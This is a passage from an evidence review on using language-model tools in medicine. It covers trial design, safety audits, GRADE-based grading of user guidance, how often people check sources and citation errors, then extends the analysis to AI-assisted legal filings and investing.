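The formula treats every patient as independent. But patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, because that officer's strengths and weaknesses affect all of them. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the number of patients by a design effect:

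design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of patients per officer, and *ρ* measures how similar the outcomes of the same officer's patients are. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which implies that *ρ* is about 0.0056. Even this slight similarity raises the required number of patients by half.

| | Patients per group | Total |
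|---|---|---|
| Ignoring clustering | 10,800 | 21,600 |
| Allowing for clustering | 16,200 | 32,400 |
| Also allowing for 10% lost to follow-up | 18,000 | 36,000 |

The Kenyan trial analyzed fewer than a third of the 32,400 patients. Under the same assumptions, a trial of its size would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting this improvement.

Recruiting more patients for the same officers would not have solved the problem, because each additional patient per officer adds less information. With 103 officers, even an unlimited number of patients would provide only as much information as about 18,000 independent ones, fewer than the 21,600 needed. At 90 patients each, the trial would need about 360 officers, more than three times as many as took part.

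Choosing patients at higher risk helps much more. If treatment failed for 10% of patients instead of 2%, researchers could detect the same relative improvement, from 10% to 7.5%, with about 4,000 patients before allowing for clustering. But the result might not apply to the coughs and rashes that make up much of primary care.

A trial of a different kind of AI measured a more common outcome and randomized patients individually. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a system that analyzed the heart tracings of 15,965 hospital patients and warned physicians about those at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group whose physicians received warnings died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The benefit was mostly among patients whose tracings the system had classified as high-risk. The result shows that software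 that advises physicians can reduce deaths, and that a feasible trial can detect the effect. Because the system was not a language model, the result doesn't show that a language model would save lives.

### Other trials in routine care

The clearest positive result from a language model in routine care concerns time. It comes from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the paper cited earlier for finding that physicians weren't copying the chatbot's notes wholesale. Its trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to talk to the chatbot alone, talk to it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. The chatbot took a medical history and wrote a report that suggested diagnoses and tests.

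Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot on their own and 4.4 minutes for those who hadn't used it. Those who had used it also found it easier to communicate with the specialist, rating this 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44. Help from staff made no difference to either result. These benefits matter in a crowded hospital, and they were easy to detect because every patient has a consultation time, whereas only one in 50 has a treatment failure.

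However, the trial was not designed to measure whether patients recovered better. The specialists also knew which patients had used the chatbot, since the comparison group's reports contained only age and sex, and this may have influenced their ratings. It would be reasonable to tell patients to complete such an interview before an appointment if a hospital offers one, but not to promise them better treatment.

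AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarizes a comparison of two scribes with usual note-taking in outpatient visits. Both scribes improved some measures of clinicians' burnout but still made clinically significant mistakes, so doctors who use one need to read the note before signing it.

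The University of Birmingham cautions that the Kenyan results may not carry over to richer countries, where care is already better. The tool would have fewer errors to catch there but could still send as many unnecessary alerts, so a smaller share of its alerts might be useful.

### Harms too rare for a trial

Six patients died during the Kenyan trial and 27 were hospitalized. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The odds ratio for death or hospital admission was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds to almost double. The researchers call the tool safe in the paper's abstract, but warn in the discussion that finding no difference isn't evidence of equal safety. That warning is more accurate than the abstract. They say detecting modest differences in such rare events could take more than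 100,000 patients.

In the 2025 study, Penda found no case in 20,589 visits where the tool's advice caused harm. This gives little reassurance, because if something doesn't happen in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Here that upper limit is about 1.5 per 10,000 visits, or nearly 60 patients a year at Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The calculation also assumes that staff noticed and reported every harm.

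Incident reports are more useful for finding out how harm happens. Penda received 12 safety reports during the study, two of which involved deaths. One of the patients who died was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but at that time the software didn't display red alerts reliably. This one report was enough to justify fixing the display, and an average error rate would not have revealed the fault.

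The other patient who died was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose officer didn't have the tool. Penda still ran it for these officers and recorded its alerts without showing them, so reviewers could see that it would have flagged the case. Any organization could do the same before its staff start using a tool, and compare the alerts with what later happened to patients.

Reports of cases where the tool helped a clinician find a problem are also useful. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that it had prompted her to refer a child whose heart problem she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the problem.

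Incident reports also miss bad advice that does no harm. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report that, before the trial, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from the tool's first version. The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 records (7.8%), and officers had at least partly adopted it in 67 of those. Follow-up found no injured patients, so an incident system would probably have recorded nothing. In another 118 cases, the tool had reduced a risk in the officer's original notes.

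An audit's result depends on who judges the cases. Penda's quality team had earlier checked 100 randomly chosen cases from this version and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful by the team's standards, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would have been about 1 in 3,000. The team was probably more lenient than the later panel, which also counted minor concerns. Someone outside the organization should therefore judge at least some of the cases.

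Fewer reports can also mean that people have stopped reporting. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes an assistant that a European hospital tested with 28 physicians and then opened to all staff. More than 1,000 people used it over five months, but the hospital received less feedback than during the pilot. Yuksel recommends adding automated monitoring.

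Investigators can learn much more from a report if the software saved the model version, the notes it received, the advice it displayed and what the clinician did next. After the infant's death, Penda's reviewers couldn't tell whether the officer had seen the alerts, because the software didn't yet record when officers acknowledged them.

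## Writing, testing and renewing the guidance

Trials and incident reports can reveal a problem, but someone still has to write an instruction that a worried patient or a busy doctor will follow. It is better to start with the decision the guidance is meant to support, because writers who start with a familiar instruction, such as "check the sources", may never ask which mistake it is supposed to prevent.

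### From a decision to a review date

1. State the decision and the user. "Adults at home deciding whether a new symptom can wait until tomorrow" is specific enough to test, but "patients using AI" isn't.
2. State the failure to prevent. Here, the chatbot advises waiting and someone with an emergency stays at home. Also name the opposite error that an instruction could cause, such as needless trips to the hospital.
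3. Choose the instruction. Compare it with other ways to prevent the failure, including a change to the software.
4. Grade the evidence that following the instruction prevents the failure.
5. Word it as an action with a trigger, which is an event the user will notice, such as being about to sign a prescription.
6. Test the wording on the people who will use it.
7. Set a date or an event for review.

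The order isn't strict. If the evidence at step 4 is weak, or if nobody follows the wording in a test, the author may go back and choose a different instruction.

### Grading evidence with GRADE

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is an established method for rating medical evidence and the recommendations that panels draw from it. A panel rates its certainty about each important outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high and other studies of an intervention at low, according to *Core GRADE 4* (2025). The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) describes five reasons a panel can lower the rating, each by one or two levels. The questions below adapt these reasons to language models.

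| Reason to lower the rating | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Did many participants drop out, or did the people scoring the answers know who was in which group? |
| Inconsistency | Did similar studies, or different models, give very different results? |
| Indirectness | Did the study use other users, another tool, another wording or another outcome than the guide has in mind? |
| Imprecision | Is the confidence interval compatible with both a useful benefit and none? |
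| Publication bias | Could studies with disappointing results be missing? |

A panel can also raise the rating if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the remaining biases would have hidden it. The overall rating is usually the lowest rating given to any outcome critical to the decision, as BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains.

The strength of the recommendation is a separate judgment. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) generally reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty. When certainty is low, the recommendation should be conditional except in special circumstances.

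GRADE has no separate level for expert opinion, because experts are always interpreting some evidence, which the panel should identify. The expert agreement behind the SMART guide or the ESMO guidance therefore doesn't qualify for a rating by itself.

Tests of a model without users don't fit the scheme well, but the handbook's treatment of laboratory studies helps. Panels usually lower the rating of animal studies by two levels, yet laboratory tests of which antibiotics still work on a resistant bacterium can be high-quality evidence for choosing a drug. Similarly, a model test can be direct evidence of what the model advises but only indirect evidence of what patients will do.

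### Two instructions graded

For example, guidance might advise a patient to "say which error matters more". The critical outcome is whether people with an emergency get emergency care. In the experiment by Yamin and colleagues, stating a cost ratio raised by about half the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught. The evidence can start at high certainty, like evidence from a trial, because the researchers controlled the prompt. It loses two levels for indirectness, because no patient took part and the prompt read like a textbook exercise. It loses another for inconsistency, because some models hardly responded to the ratio, which leaves very low certainty.

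A public guide can still suggest such a sentence as a conditional recommendation, because using it takes so little effort. A hospital can go further and test the exact wording on the exact model it uses, which removes part of the indirectness.

The critical outcomes for the recommendation "Write your own assessment before reading the model's" are better decisions overall and resistance to wrong advice. The randomized trial by Everett and colleagues found no clear overall difference in decisions between writing first and reading the model's assessment first. This evidence drops one level for imprecision and another for indirectness, because the clinicians worked on vignettes with an old model. The certainty that the order makes little difference to decisions overall is therefore low.

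On the second outcome it is very low. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the model's answer first. Guide writers shouldn't promise that writing first leads to better decisions, but they can give the narrower reason that a model given the doctor's diagnoses tends to repeat them.

Another reader might rate either instruction one level differently. GRADE doesn't prevent such disagreements, but it does show where they arise.

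### Do people open the sources?

The advice to "ask for sources and open them" works only if people open the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed browsing by 900 American adults throughout March 2025. When Google showed an AI-written summary, people clicked one of its sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits without a summary.

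The searches covered every topic, and people may check more carefully when they are worried about their health. The team collected the summaries in April, after the searches, and matched clicks to at most three sources each, so it may have missed some clicks.

People check citations somewhat more often in studies, but still rarely. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants checked a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.8%. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students used ChatGPT's references most, but even there the click rate was only about 12%. Their satisfaction with most of the chatbots was above 4 out of 5.

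AI users appear more careful in surveys than in the logs. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025 for *When Should I Trust This?*. Only 39 said they never verify answers, though only 14 said they always do. The survey and the logs are compatible if most people check occasionally.

None of these studies tested a guide, so they show the baseline that an instruction has to improve on. An earlier example assumed that 30% of people open the sources, and at that rate the instruction corrected 8 of 100 seriously wrong answers. If everything else stays the same, it corrects fewer than 3 of 100 when 10% open them, and about one in 370 when 1% do.

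### Do the sources support the answer?

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an older but much-cited result. According to the summary in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support.

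Newer models are still unreliable at citing papers. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 35.3% of the references from the five models released in 2026 were fabricated, and only 31.8% were correct in every detail. Across all 26 models, the share of fabricated references ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%.

A real reference can be just as useless. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a test on rare neuromuscular diseases in which Claude Opus 4.6, prompted to cite papers from the PubMed database, gave 577 references:

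| Reference | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the case | 88 | 15.3% |
| A real paper on something else | 455 | 78.9% |
| Nonexistent | 34 | 5.9% |

A user who only checked whether each paper existed would have caught 34 of the 489 bad references, or 7%. Rare diseases are a hard case, and systems that search before answering invent far fewer references. But the result shows that telling users to "make sure the link works" is poor advice.

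The effect of opening a source is less clear. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who verified sources were better at telling when they could rely on an AI's answer, though they still relied on it too much. These people may have been more careful to begin with. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, however, physicians often gave up correct answers when a passage seemed to support the model's wrong one.

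No trial appears to have randomly assigned people to receive this instruction and measured their decisions. The certainty of the evidence therefore starts at low and drops at least one level for indirectness, to very low. Reading a source takes much longer than typing a sentence, so the instruction should apply only where an error would matter most.

### Vague and usable wording

| Vague | Usable |
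|---|---|
| "Tell the chatbot what matters to you." | For patients: "When you ask whether a symptom can wait, add: 'If this could realistically be an emergency, tell me to go now, even if it's probably nothing.'" |
| "Use your own judgment first." | For doctors: "Before you open the assistant, write your leading diagnosis in the notes. Don't tell the assistant what it is until it has answered." |
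| "Check the sources." | For doctors: "Before you act on a dose or a drug interaction, open the source and find the sentence that states it for a patient like yours. If you can't, use your usual drug reference." |

Each usable version specifies a moment and an action that an observer could see. The last one also includes what to do if the check fails, which guides often leave out.

A narrow trigger also saves time. Suppose a doctor asks a tool 15 questions a day and needs two minutes to open and read a source. Checking every answer takes half an hour. If only three answers concern doses or interactions, checking just those takes six minutes, and the doctor is more likely to keep doing it.

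### Testing the wording on users

A first test can be very small. The author gives ten intended readers the instruction and a working chatbot, watches what they do, and asks them afterward what they thought it meant. If one reader in five would misunderstand it, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 89%:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

This finds confusing wording but can't show that the instruction helps. Showing that requires a randomized trial of the instruction, using a model that is wrong about as often as the real product. Researchers should also record how many people followed the instruction, how long it took, and how often each group accepted right and wrong advice.

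Before testing an instruction, guidance writers should decide which result would make them drop it. Otherwise they will be tempted to keep an instruction that hardly anyone followed, on the grounds that it can't hurt.

### Warnings and checklists

General warnings have a poor record. The standing notice failed in the study by Kıyak and colleagues, whereas the accuracy figure and traffic light helped in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. To be useful, a warning probably has to include information about the particular answer.

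Even then, the effect may be small. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot conversation each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some people saw a confidence label, a percentage or source icons, and others saw no cue. The cues slightly changed people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. People were skeptical of the medical answers whichever cue they saw. The experiment measured opinions about the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether the cues would change a decision.

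Warnings can also make people too distrustful. In another experiment Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers.

The OARS rule is close to a checklist, since it reminds people to ask about four things. It only slightly improved the answers they got about screening. Coaching may have helped Penda's officers resolve more of their red alerts, so a clinic that introduces a checklist should plan to follow up on its use.

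Such lists are often too long. The SMART guide has five steps, but following them all takes about ten actions. People in a hurry will skip some, and the author can't choose which. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said she clicks on sources, but probably wouldn't in a rush. People often ask urgent medical questions in a rush, so the most important action should come first and make sense without the rest.

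People can also read a check as permission. The same interviewee also said that if a chatbot said it was very confident, she would assume it had already verified the answer and she didn't need to. A patient version of the source instruction could backfire in the same way. "Before you change your medicine, find the sentence in the source" might suggest to patients that they can change it once they have found the sentence. A patient guide should tell them to call the pharmacist or doctor instead. A good way to find this problem is to ask test readers what an instruction allows them to stop doing.

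### When software should do the work

If software can carry out a step every time without information that only the user has, the step should usually be a default instead of an instruction. Finding the passage behind a claim is a good candidate. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted excerpts tied to specific claims because these take less effort to check than links.

Some models can already back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. When *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this, Claude Opus 5 complied 100% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. Software can then check automatically that the quoted words appear in the source. It is harder to check that they support the claim or apply to the patient, so the doctor still needs an instruction, but a shorter one.

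A hospital could build the other two instructions into its software too:

| Instruction | Possible default | What remains for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Say which error matters more | A cautious cost ratio in the system prompt | Asking for more caution |
| Write your own assessment first | The assistant's answer stays hidden until the doctor enters a diagnosis, which the software doesn't pass on | Making a serious attempt |
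| Ask for sources and open them | The quoted passage appears beside each claim | Judging whether it supports the claim and fits the patient |

Defaults can cause problems too. A doctor who has to enter a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer may type anything to get past the screen, and a mistake in a default affects everyone who uses the system. Defaults therefore need testing, just as instructions do. People who use a public chatbot at home can't install these defaults, which is the main reason to keep writing instructions for the public.

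### Why the evidence ages

The Oxford trial appeared about 16 months after its team finished collecting data, and *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* appeared about eight months after its panel finished work. Models change much faster. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) lists new models that five companies released or announced between 30 June and 21 July 2026.

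Iacono also examined 40 studies from the preceding year. The median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days when the study appeared, and 395 days among journal articles. Only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model. He chose the studies for variety, so these figures don't describe the whole field.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a much larger audit, found a similar problem. It identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, and measured how far the tested models were behind the best one available at the time of the test. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points.

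Only 18.4% of the full texts stated when the tests took place, and a guideline author can't judge the age of a result without that date. The team had to estimate it for most papers. Among the 746 scored papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. It is unclear how many conclusions would change with a better model.

A language model can summarize the latest studies for people updating a guide, but Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fast information and slow evidence in the large language models era* that such a summary becomes evidence only after someone has appraised it. They call these summaries "fast information" and contrast them with the slow evidence of appraised studies and guidelines. They acknowledge that systematic reviews may be out of date when they appear and that guidelines can lag by years.

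They report that models extracted specified data from papers with over 98% accuracy, but agreed with expert judgments about risk of bias only 57–70% of the time. This supports using a model to find new studies and extract their numbers, while a person does the grading. But one of the studies they cite for the lower figures tested Claude 2, an older model, so this division of labor also needs retesting. Their point that someone has to appraise a summary before relying on it doesn't depend on a particular error rate.

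### What lasts and what to retest

Old trials remain useful if guidance writers separate the findings about people from the findings about models. The *GRADE Handbook* gives a similar example from medicine. Penicillin cured gonorrhea in old trials, but a panel can reasonably recommend other antibiotics today because of current laboratory results on resistance, without repeating the trials. Guidance writers can likewise combine an old trial of how people use advice with a recent test of how often the model is wrong.

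| Finding | How long it may last | What should prompt a new test |
|---|---|---|
| People leave out important symptoms | Years, unless chatbots get better at asking | A change in how the chatbot asks questions |
| People rarely open sources | Years, but it depends on the display | Quotes or sources in a new place |
| The model misses a certain share of emergencies | Until the next version | Any new model or reasoning level |
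| The model follows a stated cost ratio | Until the next version | Any new model or reasoning level |
| General skepticism helps users | As long as the model is often wrong | A large change in its accuracy |

Findings about people also depend on the model. Doctors may trust a model more after a year of good answers, and then miss errors they would have caught before.

Repeating every test after every release would be too expensive. Iacono suggests choosing in advance a small set of cases that could change the conclusion, such as difficult cases and important past failures. For a triage chatbot, a hospital might use 30 emergencies, including the asthma attack that ChatGPT Health usually missed, and 30 less urgent cases to count false alarms. The hospital should word the cases as patients would and run each one several times. It should also check whether the recommended sentence still changes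 the advice, and whether a sample of cited passages supports the claims beside them.

Such a set can detect a serious deterioration but can't prove a model is safe. If the new version misses none of the 30 emergencies, its true miss rate on similar cases could still be as high as about 10%, and repeating the same cases won't lower that limit much. If it misses a case that the old version always caught, the hospital should find out why before switching.

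An institution can make this retest a condition of every update. The author of a public guide often won't know when a chatbot has changed, so the guide needs a regular review, perhaps every six months, and another after any major release, serious incident or new trial. Putting error rates in a separate dated note that names the version tested lets the author update them without rewriting the guide.

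Reviewers should also be able to remove an instruction, such as the Australian lesson about which questions not to ask ChatGPT, if better models have made it harmful.

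## Using the medical evidence in law and finance

A medical finding can guide lawyers or investors if the conditions it depends on also hold in their work. Findings about how people describe problems are the most likely to carry over. A tenant who doesn't know that the date on an eviction notice matters may leave it out, just as people in the Oxford trial left out symptoms. Other findings depend on features of medicine that law and finance may not share.

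### Five things to compare

1. Who can detect an error? "Check the answer" helps only people who can recognize a wrong one.
2. How soon does an error show? People can learn when to trust a tool only if they find out about its mistakes.
3. Can anyone undo the harm? This affects how much caution is worth paying for.
4. How often is the model wrong? General skepticism helps with a poor model and does harm with a good one.
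5. Who is liable? People who will pay for a mistake have more reason to check.

| | Symptom at home | Citation in a court filing | Long-term investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can detect an error | A clinician, perhaps only after an examination | Anyone who looks up the case | Anyone, for a fee; nobody in advance, for a return |
| When it shows | Within hours or after years | Often when the judge or the other side reads the filing | Often after years |
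| Whether anyone can undo it | Sometimes not | Often, with a corrected filing | The investor can sell, but can't recover lost growth |
| How often the model is wrong | Varies by condition and version | Invented cases seem to be falling; subtler errors are harder to count | Unclear |
| Who is liable | The patient suffers the harm; a clinician answers for their own advice | Whoever signs the filing | The investor usually bears the loss |

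Each column describes a single task because the answers vary within each field. In law, it is easy to check whether a cited case exists, but checking whether a client should accept a settlement is at least as hard as checking a diagnosis.

### What courts tell lawyers to check

Lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of their filings however they produce them (KIOS, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026). In 2024, the American Bar Association applied such duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, which is advisory.

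An article in the National Law Review criticizes the opinion for letting a lawyer's past experience with a tool justify less checking. The opinion itself calls these tools "a rapidly moving target", so experience with one version may not apply to the next. The criticism is convincing for citations, because they take little time to look up. But for a summary of 10,000 documents, which nobody could recheck in full, a recent test on a sample may be the best evidence a lawyer can get.

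Courts have since written more specific rules. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025) requires every filing before one judge to include a certificate stating whether anyone used generative AI. If so, each person who helped draft the filing must certify that a human reviewed the AI's text and that the citations are real.

The Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) require anyone who signs a filing to represent that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". According to the National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026), the rule took effect on 15 June 2026, covers people without a lawyer and doesn't require disclosure of AI use. It replaced local orders that did.

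Florida's wording will probably last longer. Joe Patrice, a legal journalist, told KIOS that disclosure will become useless once AI is part of nearly all the software lawyers use. A duty to verify citations doesn't depend on which software produced them.

Connecticut's judges now require lawyers and self-represented people to independently verify AI-produced citations, authorities and evidence, as Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports. In November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, went further than any other federal appeals court. Its rule requires filers to certify that a human verified every cited authority and quotation, according to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. From the start of 2027, violations can lead to a fine or dismissal of the appeal.

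### How many filings contain invented material

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains the most widely cited count, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on content an AI had invented. The database had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A separate tracker for Britain has reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

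The worldwide number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of 19% in six months. The fourth quarter was incomplete, with 117 cases so far, and decisions may take time to reach the database. Even so, 2026 has been worse than 2025. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025.

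Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. Florida's rule can't explain the fall in the second quarter, because it took effect only two weeks before the quarter ended. To find out whether certification works, researchers would need to compare courts that adopted a rule with similar courts that had not yet done so.

Charlotin concludes that there aren't that many cases, all things considered, but his count is a minimum. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many invented citations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all those they notice, and that most state trial court decisions are hard to find. Nobody knows how many filings involved AI, so the count can't show how often AI-assisted filings go wrong.

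### Why "check every citation" is easier to follow than "check the diagnosis"

A lawyer can find out within minutes whether a cited document exists, because legal citations refer to public documents. A doctor has no register of correct diagnoses to check against, and may have to wait weeks to see how an illness develops.

Other people can repeat the legal check too. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free software from the Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection. The opposing lawyer also has a strong incentive to find a fake citation, whereas usually nobody is trying to prove a patient's chatbot wrong.

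Checking every citation matters because small error rates add up. If each citation has a 1% chance of being invented and the errors are independent, about a quarter of briefs with 30 citations will contain at least one fake:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

If one of the 30 citations is fake, a clerk who looks up five at random has a one-in-six chance of finding it, but software can look up all 30.

But people don't always follow the instruction. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had found fabricated quotes in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotes that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. He already had a specific warning, so a general reminder would probably not have helped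 him. The Tenth Circuit's requirement of *human* verification at least rules out asking the same chatbot to check itself.

Review also fails when people check only that a case exists. Legal Reader reports that LawDistrict, a company that analyzed 3,609 errors in court filings, classified 53% as invented citations, 20% as false quotations and 26% as misdescriptions of real cases. Looking up each case would catch the invented citations, and searching its text would catch the false quotations, but someone has to read the case to catch a misdescription.

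These percentages probably understate misdescriptions, because judges are less likely to notice them. Even so, checking whether each source exists catches far more here than it would have among the references on rare neuromuscular diseases.

That advantage may shrink as models improve. Hicks cites recent tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Every case in such a brief can be real and every quotation accurate, so catching a harmful concession takes a lawyer who knows the client.

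In LawDistrict's analysis, 60% of the American cases with invented citations involved people representing themselves. They can look up a case for free, but the established services that show whether it is still good law require a subscription. Advice to consult a lawyer, like advice to see a doctor, is little help to someone who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't get one.

### Trials with law students

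Randomized trials show that language models make legal work faster and often better written, but the evidence on accuracy is weaker. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), an early trial of GPT-4, found large gains in speed and only slight, inconsistent gains in quality.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, which searches legal sources. Each of 127 law students did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). The tools raised productivity by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks.

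The working paper also reported that quality improved in four of the six tasks, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). Most of the improvement was in clarity, organization and professionalism, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. The Kenyan clinics had a similar result, with better notes but no clear change in treatment failure.

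Work done with Vincent contained 3 hallucinations, compared with 11 for o1-preview. This favors tools that search legal sources, but the numbers are small and the tools differ in other ways. Searching doesn't eliminate hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 evaluation of specialist legal research products, found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, although some vendors had promised hallucination-free citations. All these products are now old.

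Another trial, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, is relevant to the advice to "form your own view first". About 100 law students summarized legal materials, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. Those who used AI for the summary did 50% to 70% better on it. They also did better on the next step, which everyone completed without AI, so early use of AI didn't weaken their later reasoning, at least within one exercise.

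Everyone then used AI to revise their memos. Weak memos often improved and strong ones sometimes got worse, which the law school interprets as AI replacing careful thought. However, chance could produce part of this pattern, because memos that scored high partly through luck in the grading would tend to score lower the second time even if the revision changed nothing. The trial had no group that revised without AI, so it can't separate the two explanations. It is still sensible to keep the original and compare each change with it.

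### A trial on consumer debt

The most informative trial of AI assistance in law also concerns credit. When a company sues over an unpaid debt and the borrower doesn't respond, the court can order payment by default. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had issued such an order. The court should have refused the order in 4% of the cases and reduced the amount in 10%.

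Borrowers respond in only 6% of these cases, so there is usually no opponent looking for mistakes. The court's own review therefore matters more than in ordinary litigation, where an opponent makes bad citations easy to catch.

Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the company sued in time. For each, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and shows the relevant passages from the case file, which averages 55 pages. Software first confirms that the quoted words appear in the file. The team trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant.

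| | Average accuracy across the seven requirements |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 88% |
| Assistant alone | 93% |
| Students with the assistant | 94% |

The assistant raised students' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by 25.9%. Students sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on questions that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's errors. In several diagnostic trials, physicians with a model did worse than the model alone. In this study, students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone, although the difference could be due to chance.

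One likely reason is that a reviewer can confirm a date of last payment from a quoted line much faster than by searching 55 pages. A diagnosis rarely depends on one line. But every assisted student saw both the recommendations and the quotes, so we can't tell from the trial how much the quotes contributed. Worledge and colleagues cite a separate experiment with 206 law students that offers some support for this explanation. Highlighting passages in legal complaints cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither reading time nor quality.

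There is less evidence about the errors that would hurt borrowers most, because only 11 of the reviewed cases had defects serious enough to block a judgment. Students caught about eight of these without the assistant and nine with it.

### Investing and borrowing

The debt trial tested people who apply legal requirements to documents. Neither that trial nor the medical trials involved people following a model's advice about investing or borrowing, so instructions for those decisions have to rely on the five comparisons.

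The biggest difference from medicine is how long a financial error can stay hidden. Suppose a chatbot recommends a fund that charges one percentage point a year more than an otherwise identical one. If $10,000 grows at 5% a year in the cheaper fund, it becomes about $43,200 after 30 years. In the recommended fund, it grows at 4% and becomes about $32,400, a quarter less.

The investor is unlikely to notice from the returns. If the funds hold slightly different shares, the yearly gap between them might vary by about 5 points through luck. The average gap over *n* years then has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of 5 ÷ √*n* points. For a true gap of 1 point to be twice that size, the investor would need

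*n* = (2 × 5 ÷ 1)² = 100 years

"Trust the chatbot if its past advice worked" is therefore bad advice for investors. A better instruction is "Before you invest, find the yearly fee in the fund's official document". The fee is easy to check before buying, much like a citation, but no document can confirm a predicted return. A borrower could likewise check the interest rate and total repayment in a loan contract.

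Cost ratios may be easier to use in finance, because both errors often have a price. If an adviser charges $300 and would prevent a $6,000 tax penalty, the fee is worth paying when the chance of the penalty exceeds 5%. But the user still needs a realistic estimate of that chance, and chatbots' poor calibration in the triage tests is a reason not to rely on one for it.

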